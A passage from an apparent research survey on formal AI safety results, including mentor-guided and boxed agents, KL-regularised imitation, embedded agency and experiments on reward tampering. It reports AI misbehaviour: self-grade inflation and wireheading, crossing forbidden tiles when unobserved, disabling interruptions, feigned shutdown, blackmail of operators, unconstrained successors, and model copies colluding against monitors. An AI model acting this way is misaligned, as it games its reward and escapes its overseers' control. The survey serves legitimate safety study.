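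where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world. The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof. For every such event, the agent's hypotheses include a doomed copy of the true world, which is identical until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true world's weight. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the copy into account. In the worst case, causing $E$ is then worth nothing, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

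The doomed copy closely resembles the twin in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which also gives zero reward forever after a forbidden step. That unfounded expectation ruined their agent's performance, but here it keeps the agent safe while the mentor supplies the experience it would otherwise miss. Designers don't need to describe the catastrophe or even foresee it.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the true world starts with a weight of 1% and the doomed copy with a thousandth of that, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires $\beta=0.9999999$. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help by raising the weight of the true world.

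Even an extremely pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor's behaviour while still avoiding unfamiliar events. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run.

In practice, the weakest assumption is that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and all its doomed copies. An ideal agent can consider them all, but no practical program could. Cohen and Hutter hope that good approximations will preserve the guarantee. But an approximation that compared a few dozen learned models might leave out the copy for a danger that nobody foresaw. The guarantee also doesn't cover an event that the mentor has already caused once, even by accident.

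### An agent in a sealed room

Caution about new events is one way to keep an agent from seizing power. Another is to make power over the outside world useless to it, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends at once, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

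BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator has left the room, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. A human mentor, who is not the operator, takes over for entire episodes when BoMAI expects to learn enough from them. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and mentor episodes become rare.

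The weak point is the same ambiguity as with the magic box and the camera. BoMAI can't tell from its past rewards whether its reward is what the operator types in or what a certain memory cell in the computer contains. If it concluded that the memory cell determines its reward, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with no bad incentives doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of the world, not the designers' diagram.

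Their remedy is a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they use during an episode. A hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then compute what happened there once the episode is over, when memory use is not penalised. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward must track those events during the episode, which should take more memory. If it does, and the penalty is severe enough, then with probability close to 1 BoMAI will eventually plan only with models in which meddling outside brings no reward.

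That condition, the Space Requirements Assumption, is the one most likely to fail. It would be false if a slightly inaccurate model could simplify the room and use the memory saved to model the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) closed a related loophole by also counting the program's internal states, since a program can store information in them.

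The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at the smallest successful neural network for each of ten standard control tasks and found that tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. But the two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so the number of variables can't fully explain the width. The comparisons are also between unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about one environment contained within another. Cohen and colleagues present the data only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

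Even if the theorem holds and the agent has no ambitions outside the room, it might mislead the operator inside, because it is rewarded for convincing answers rather than correct ones. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely fix this by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that the operator could defuse any such threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works only if the operator recognises what the agent is doing, because someone who has unknowingly agreed to help won't think to do nothing. The theorem also describes only what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments for the period before that.

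### Staying close to what people do

Developers of language models already use a simpler safeguard. They first train a base model to imitate human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying from the base model. They usually measure the distance between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence, on average, an observer would get from the new model's actions that the base model was not in control. If the new model always does something to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000, that adds about 10 nats (the natural unit of information) to the divergence.

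Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. When something simple happens for the first time, the imitator has no data on how people behave afterwards, so it assigns some probability to them suddenly switching to a completely different plan. It gives more probability to plans with very short descriptions, such as "maximise the reward".

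Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that people will follow a certain plan from then on. A reward-seeking agent can then follow the plan for any length of time while diverging from the imitator by at most 6.9 nats in total, because after the first few steps the imitator assigns high probability to the rest. This is true even if the people whose behaviour it learned from never did anything similar. Training makes an imitator assign reasonable probability to what people do, but it doesn't reduce the probability of everything they would never do to zero.

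More training data helps very little. The agent can wait for the next simple unprecedented event, and as the data grows, the complexity of that event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Designers could therefore loosen the limit on divergence only extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used most of it early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. Staying silent after that used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent established this pattern only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original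 model's over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases.

It is hard to believe that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who silently ignores a student's remarks, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its distance from the base model indicated. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, though. The theorem relies on reward-maximising plans being simple because they maximise reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no one can build.

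The proposed remedy applies pessimism to imitation. The base model gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible accounts of human behavior assigns to it. Suppose one account gives action X a probability of 0.3 and action Y 0.7, and another gives Y a probability of 1. This cautious imitator gives X a probability of 0 and Y 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a person for help. If the true account is among those included, an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large language model. The approach would also keep the agent from some superhuman achievements, because people have never done those things.

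### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar caution from an agent that maximises an ordinary average. Its behaviour, like that of Martin and colleagues' suicidal agent, depends on where its rewards lie within the range it considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, $-L$, which never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar situations to stay good. In an unfamiliar situation, hypotheses that predict a permanent loss of $L$ regain some weight, and the possible loss far exceeds the possible gain.

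Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and familiar work has a value of 0.5. A new scheme that offers full reward isn't worth trying if the agent sees more than a 0.05% chance of permanent loss. If every option carries at least a 0.2% chance of such a loss, the agent's best plan has a value below −1, and a mentor takes over until the outlook improves. Mentors also take control at random times for longer stretches, so that the agent can learn from them.

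Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. They also give a rate of learning, which Cohen and Hutter couldn't do for the pessimistic agent, but the rate is slow. In the schedule used for the proof, a mentor's turn starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a mentor would still control the agent about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

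The safety guarantee again concerns events that have never happened. If a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognise an event $E$, and

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a fixed constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, this one doesn't weaken when the true world is complex. But every extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the required loss. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ of more than $10^{30}$. The proven limit on how often the agent calls a mentor out of caution grows in proportion to $L$, so at that setting it no longer shows that such calls will be rare within any realistic lifetime.

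The agent is incomputable. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to cure a disease that no mentor could cure. The assumption most likely to fail is that the mentors are safe. They must avoid catastrophe both in ordinary situations and in any situation the agent has created by the time they take over. A driving instructor may be an excellent driver and still crash if a pupil hands over the wheel at high speed in a bend. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of what other policies have done. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its safety constraints, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

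## An agent that stands outside its world

An agent that builds a successor or opens its own reward sensor is a machine within its environment, but most of the theorems so far treat it as a policy outside the environment that sends actions in and gets percepts back. This is the dualistic model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suspect that the game is running their mind.

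The assumption that an agent stands outside its world is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but it is a poor fit for research on tampering. A robot's reward sensor and planning processor sit in the same body, and a robot that can reach one can probably reach the other. AIXI can consider a world in which hitting a certain computer leads to a reward of 0 forever, but not one in which hitting the computer makes AIXI plan badly afterwards, because it plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step.

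### Letting in one part at a time

The papers work around this by treating one part of the agent as part of the world. That part is the agent's inputs in the delusion box, its sensors in value reinforcement learning, and its next policy in the work on self-modification. The agent picks that policy knowing exactly what each choice will do.

In each case, the rest of the agent stays outside its world. The self-modifying agent can replace its policy, but it can't misremember its history or misjudge its successor, and nobody else can rewrite it. This is a sensible way to study one danger at a time, since a proof has to hold something fixed, but each theorem covers only the kind of interference included in its model.

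### Actions as evidence

For AIXI, an action is only a way to influence the world, but an action by an agent inside the world is also evidence about the machine that produced it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence of bad air in the room.

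Their model gives the environment a hidden state $s$, which can include facts about the agent that the agent can't see. The agent's model of the world, $\mu$, assigns probabilities to percepts and also to the agent's own actions. Philosophers disagree about how such an agent should predict the result of an action $a_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{causal:}\quad & \sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h_{<t})\;\mu(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)\\
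\text{evidential:}\quad & \sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h_{<t}a_t)\;\mu(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The evidential agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about the hidden state, while the causal agent doesn't, because the action can't change that state. Earlier work had compared evidential and causal decision theory on single decisions, and Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to sequences of actions and percepts.

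One example builds on Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and an open box contains $1,000. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the agent signs, the predictor fills the closed box.

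| Plan | Causal value | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Without the contract, the causal agent gives the closed box an even chance of being full whatever it does, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and it expects $501,000. Signing would leave it with $700,000, so it signs, and it would have paid up to $499,000 to do so. The contract is worth even more than the agent thinks, because a causal agent that refused would take both boxes and average only $11,000. The evidential agent treats taking one box as strong evidence that the box is full, so it refuses to sign and expects $990,000.

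Such predictors are less far-fetched for AI systems than for people, because someone may be able to read the system's source code. They also don't need to be very accurate. At these stakes, the evidential agent would take one box if the predictor were right more than 50.05% of the time.

Evidential reasoning goes wrong in other cases. Suppose a parasite infects half of all agents and makes them fond of cats. Given the chance to pet a kitten, 80% of infected agents do so, against 20% of healthy ones. Petting has a utility of 1 and the illness −10. The evidential agent values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it leaves the kitten alone, although petting can't infect anyone. The causal agent values petting at −4 and abstaining at −5, so it pets the kitten.

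An evidential agent choosing a sequence of actions can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence, and the two can lead to different choices. In another version of the example, a doctor can cure the parasite before the agent meets any kitten, but the visit lowers the agent's utility by 4. An agent that updates only on its next action values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it goes. An agent that updates on its whole plan treats the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and doesn't go. An agent deciding whether to let someone inspect its reward sensor could make the same mistake.

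Everitt and colleagues concluded that neither theory is the final answer. Their agents are also only partly inside the world. Each starts with an accurate model of its surroundings that leaves out the agent's own reasoning. If an agent plays against a copy of its own program, the copy defects exactly when the agent does, but this link is logical, so the researchers' causal graphs have no arrow for it.

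### AIXIs that can model one another

An AIXI's predictions are not guaranteed to become accurate in a world that contains a second AIXI, because the first AIXI's hypotheses do not include such a world.

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and choose the best response to their beliefs. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

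Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players consider only strategies that cooperate until a set time, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such beliefs is another strategy of this type. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it. Adding the missing response to the class doesn't help, because it changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses.

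Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a class that contains every computable policy and the best responses too. They used a device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Two programs can't predict each other by simulation, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. Instead, both consult an oracle, an imaginary source of answers that no ordinary program could compute. A program asks whether program $T$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, and $T$ may consult the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

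1. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, the answer is yes.
2. If $T$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$, the answer is no.
3. In all other cases, the oracle may answer either way, or at random.

The third rule prevents paradox. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, $T$ would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither of the first two rules applies.

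An agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.6, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the first action. When two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and other such agents can include it in their hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are also limit computable, so a program could approximate these agents' exact policies, which it could not do for AIXI's.

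### What the agents converge to

Agents that can model each other can still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. With suitably dogmatic priors, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. Each could win every round by changing its play, but each expects disaster if it does.

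Thompson sampling solves this, as it did for single agents. For any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others approaches 1. The theorem covers every computable environment with several agents, and the agents don't have to know at the start that the others exist.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. Leike and Taylor, who also co-wrote this paper, now accept that the 2016 version neither stated nor proved such a solution. The new paper shows that purely Bayesian players come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesian. The 2016 paper had claimed that they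 need to know this.

The convergence theorem has limits as a safety result. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so agents that understand each other perfectly may still end up badly off. Thompson sampling also explores in the way that eventually leads an agent into every accessible trap. The theorem assumes that all the agents share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They consider this more plausible when a single agent models itself, or perhaps among members of a common culture.

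### The objection from MIRI

Although MIRI researchers helped build these agents, the institute's work on embedded agency raises a more basic objection. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent also couldn't hold every possible world in mind, as a Bayesian agent is supposed to.

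*Embedded Agency* lists several problems besides the grain of truth problem. One is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the result of a calculation one hasn't finished. An agent may also discover that the world isn't made of the things its goals refer to, or may need to work out how many copies of itself exist. Reflective oracles don't help with logical uncertainty, because agents that use them still have unlimited computing power. A real agent that rewrites itself would have to predict its successor's behaviour with limited computing power.

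### Embedded versions of AIXI

The most obvious fix is to let AIXI predict its own actions with the same universal prior that it uses for percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Their "joint AIXI" can indeed fail, even in a very simple world where each percept just repeats the agent's last action. For some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability it gives to what actually happens falls to zero. Rescaling its predictions so that they always sum to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world. It remains open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, and whether rescaling is enough when the world involves chance.

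Wyeth and Hutter prefer the agents with reflective oracles, though they say it is unclear how such an agent would handle repeated self-improvement. They also discuss a more radical 2012 proposal by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just some bits on the tape of the computer that runs the world. This proposal covers every way the world could affect the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

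*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote with researchers at Google, takes self-prediction much further. Its agents form hypotheses about whole universes that contain them, and they learn about others by observing themselves. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simplicity makes an agent expect others to resemble it. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

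These agents reason evidentially, so they can cooperate where classical game theory recommends defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting $5-4q$. The agent cooperates if $q$ is above about 71%, a condition easily met when the opponent is an exact copy. This can be bad for people. If developers used one copy of a model to guard another, the same reasoning could lead the two to cooperate without exchanging a message.

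### Which results survive

Most of the warnings also apply to agents that are part of their world, because one example of a world in which things go wrong is enough to support a warning. The safety guarantees are harder to extend to these agents, because they have to rule out every way harm could occur, including through the agent's own workings.

| Earlier result | Without the separation |
|---|---|
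| Predictions become accurate for the actions the agent takes | Holds for agents with a reflective oracle |
| A dogmatic prior can lock in a bad policy | Holds, as in the coin game |
| No agent can cope with arbitrary reward corruption | Holds, since the paired worlds can contain identical agents |
| Asymptotically optimal agents try everything | Should hold with a reflective oracle, whose larger class includes the altered worlds used in the proof |
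| A realistic agent keeps its goal | Fails if the world responds to the agent's code, and unknown if the agent must learn what its changes do |
| Some designs remove the incentive to tamper | Unknown if the world can alter the agent's beliefs or planning |
| Mentors keep an agent from new catastrophes | Unknown if the agent can alter itself |

Also, if embedded agents reason evidentially, a causal influence diagram with no route to tampering doesn't show that they will ignore the reward function. No arrow runs from petting a kitten to having the parasite, but the evidential agent still changes its behaviour because of the parasite.

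The mentor guarantee that Ebtekar and Cohen proved in 2026 still assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. They also describe how a different safeguard could fail once an agent understands that people have expectations about it. Suppose designers make an agent plan as if its off button did nothing, so that it has no reason to protect the button. If the agent learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it, it may pretend to shut down when they press it. Pretending would reduce its reward, so it may first try to gain influence over the operators.

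## Tests in small environments and in trained models

Nobody can run AIXI to check the theorems, so researchers have tested weaker agents in small artificial worlds and, more recently, have tested language models. Agents that can easily tamper with their reward often learn to do so, as the theory predicts. It is harder to establish whether training makes an agent pursue reward as a goal.

### Approximate universal agents in a maze

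Aslanides wrote AIXIjs in 2016 so that people could watch approximate versions of AIXI and its variants in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, used the software to compare the agents a year later. Apart from the work on MC-AIXI-CTW, these were the only substantial experiments with AIXI at the time, and the only ones with its variants.

In most of the experiments, the agent moves through a maze of ten by ten tiles and senses only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile contains a dispenser that gives 100 points three-quarters of the time. The approximate AIXI is given the layout of the maze but not the location of the dispenser, so it uses 100 hypotheses instead of every computable world. It plans six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures.

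Several agents behaved as the theorems predict. In a larger maze, the approximate AIXI explored for a while, then settled at a poor dispenser without finding a better one, which is Orseau's "good enough effect". With a dogmatic prior, it assigned a high probability to the tiles around it being traps that would lose it 5 units of reward per step. It stayed in its corner, losing 1 unit per step, until the simulation ended.

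Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, unlike AIXI, but in 50 runs it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. It picks a tile, goes there and waits for a whole planning period of 10 to 15 steps, although after four steps without a reward it already assigns a probability of more than 99% to the tile being empty.

The experiments also exposed a weakness in some knowledge-seeking agents, the kind of agent Ring and Orseau had favoured because it does not use the delusion box. Two versions look for improbable percepts. When the maze contained a tile that produced random noise, they went to it and stopped exploring. A third version, which values only percepts that change its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored the maze.

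In the ordinary maze, the dispenser is the only source of noise, so the noise-seekers stayed there and earned more reward than the approximate AIXI. An exact AIXI with the same prior and hypotheses should do at least as well on average as any other agent. Aslanides did not strongly suspect either the planner or a bug, and left the discrepancy unexplained. It can be hard to tell whether an approximation's failure comes from the theory or from the shortcuts that made the program fast enough to run.

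To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent change its own sensors, after which every percept carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>. The agent searches for the dispenser until the tile comes within its six-step planning range, then goes straight to the tile and ignores everything else. This illustrates wireheading clearly, but the outcome was never in doubt, because the program picks the plan with the highest predicted reward and its model correctly predicts the tile's effect.

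### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, from a DeepMind team that included Leike, Everitt and Orseau, tested agents that learn by trial and error instead of planning with a model. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden performance score that measures how well the agent does what the designers want. Several environments turn problems from the earlier theory into small games. The off-switch game tests safe interruptibility, the tomato game includes a delusion box, and the boat race is a simplified version of the video game in which OpenAI's boat circled a lagoon.

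The team trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each game. A2C adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning. In the games below, visible reward and hidden performance differ.

| Game | Shortcut to visible reward | Hidden performance | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Take a detour to a button that disables interruptions | About 4 points lower with the detour | A2C pressed the button and Rainbow didn't |
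| Tomato watering | Wear a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Counts tomatoes that really are watered | Both used the bucket |
| Boat race | Go back and forth over one arrow | Counts progress around the track | Both went back and forth |
| Absent supervisor | Cross a forbidden tile when nobody is watching | 30 points lower if the agent crosses | Both crossed when unobserved |
| Side effects | Push a box where nobody can move it back | 5 or 10 points lower | Both ignored the damage |

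The off-switch result matches Orseau and Armstrong's prediction that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions, but only after a correction to the code. The correction made Rainbow learn from the action an interruption forced it to take instead of the action it had chosen.

The same indifference harmed Rainbow in the whisky game, where an agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 and, on the way, drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, the agent takes random actions 90% of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values actions as if a drunk agent will still walk straight to the gold. When the team replaced Q-learning's update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the flask.

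The indifference that makes an agent tolerate an off switch also leaves it open to damage, as with the ignorant agents in the work on self-modification. The team asked whether designers could make an algorithm like Q-learning robust to limited self-modification.

The games also tested safe exploration. Both agents learned to cross an island without touching the water, but only after each had stepped into it more than 100 times. They received a running measure of their distance from the water but had no mechanism for using it as a safety limit.

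The team acknowledged that poor hidden performance was to be expected, because the agents could not see that score. An agent cannot tell from its reward that using the bucket is cheating rather than a clever way of watering. The games are therefore most useful as minimal checks. A proposed remedy that fails in a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to work in a factory, but one that passes may have been fitted to the grid.

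### Rewards made of blocks

In the tomato game, designers put the means of tampering on a labelled tile. *REALab* (2020) describes a more natural setup where tampering follows from the simulated physics. The agent's feedback passes through registers, each made of two blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent changes the number if it bumps into a block or pushes another object against it.

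Uesato and colleagues explain that moving one of the two blocks corrupts the feedback at the next step, while moving the other corrupts all later feedback. They used these worlds to test decoupled approval.

In REALab, the feedback is part of the world, but the agent's own program is not. REALab's designers argue that avoiding tampering is no harder there than in reality, so a method that fails there should not be trusted outside it. Success is weaker evidence, because the blocks offer far fewer ways to tamper than the real world. The agent is also less likely to disturb the blocks, because they have less to do with its task than a human supervisor would.

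### Exploiting a test, tampering and wanting reward

The boat that goes back and forth exploits a flawed test without interfering with the score. It earns no more reward than it would by sailing around the track. Crossing an arrow adds 3 and each step subtracts 1, so an agent that crosses an arrow every second step earns 50 in a 100-step episode either way.

An agent that wears a bucket or moves a register tampers with the process that produces its reward. This doesn't prove that the agent wants reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, so an agent may learn to tamper without having any idea of reward.

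To find out whether an agent pursues reward as a goal, researchers have to change what it believes about the source of reward. An agent with a fixed habit would keep behaving the same way, while a reward seeker would switch to whatever behavior it now expects to be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

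### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly ask language models to evaluate their own answers, which could give the models control over their own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

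The experiment compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model's reward was an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but its reward was still the external score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

Africa and Ting first proved that inflating the grade is the best policy in the last case. If the model can always award itself 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2, it gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step. Inflating the grade gives it the maximum now and doesn't reduce what it can earn later.

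The models learned to do this. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest one, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Part of the remainder may come from the external score, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can be low even for a good summary. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

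Models that tampered didn't always stop doing the task. Mistral earned undeserved reward in arithmetic by inflating its grades, but it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

This is good evidence that a model will learn to tamper when its output directly sets its reward, but poor evidence that it wants reward, because ordinary training would raise the grades even of a network with no concept of reward. Designers can fix the immediate problem simply by ignoring the self-grades, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate them to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

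*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar behaviour in a wider range of tests. Its four "vulnerability games" include reward tampering and self-evaluation, and models trained in them often found the loopholes without being told to look for them.

### The old grids as text

Researchers have also tested language models in the 2017 gridworlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the prompt shows the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but doesn't mention goals, rewards or dangers. The models nearly always chose valid actions, so confusion about how to move can't explain their failures. One agent did well in the boat race, going steadily around the track.

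*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) summarises Çağatan and Zhao's findings from text versions of the grids. Language-model agents gamed the tasks, and reinforcement learning locked them into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. Slightly encouraging more varied behaviour had no effect on this, and strongly encouraging it made training unstable.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) makes the hazards harder to recognise. The whisky becomes an "item" worth 5 points, and the description leaves out that 90% of the agent's later actions will be random. The same problems appear in more realistic settings, such as a database migration and a compliance review, where a model can't rely on remembering the published grids.

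### A limited reward that still derailed learning

One safeguard is to limit how much an agent can gain by tampering. Metoyer tested this with small neural networks, not language models, in a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Besides the task reward, the agent has three artificial needs, which grow over time and which it can relieve by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Its total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. At every step, the agent earns the amount by which the drive has fallen. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

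$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75.$$

Metoyer then added an action that resets all the needs to zero. Using it repeatedly can't raise the total above 0.75, but an agent that also reaches the goal can earn almost 1 more. The best plan is to use the reset once or twice and then solve the task.

The agents didn't learn this plan. They solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second environment, the success rate fell from 20 out of 20 to zero. In one setting, penalizing the agent for each reset restored its success at the task.

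| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset available | 20 | – |

The agents did not favour the reset. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would use it on 14% of steps, more than twice as often as these agents did when using it carried no penalty. Their behaviour stayed close to random in other respects too, and Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task rather than learned to tamper.

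The reset stopped a standard algorithm from learning a task it could otherwise solve, even though in a small version of the grid the reset improved the best plan by only about 0.01. Incentive analysis, which measures what an agent gains by tampering, wouldn't have predicted this. A small incentive to tamper therefore doesn't guarantee that tampering will do little harm during training.

### Turner's objection

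In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned whether training makes reward an agent's goal. AIXI's formula defines an agent that maximises reward, but in most modern training an algorithm uses reward to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations led to a rewarded action. The network can become very good at earning reward without representing it.

In a well-known example, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level. It learned to run to the right, and when researchers moved the coin, it ran past it. The agent had pursued neither the coin nor the reward, although its behaviour in training was consistent with pursuing either.

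Turner also challenged the mathematical results that seem to contradict this view. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying everything. Turner argued that if such a guarantee applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts. But someone who foresees addiction can decline the drug, and so never receive the reward that would create the craving. A capable agent might avoid wireheading for the same reason.

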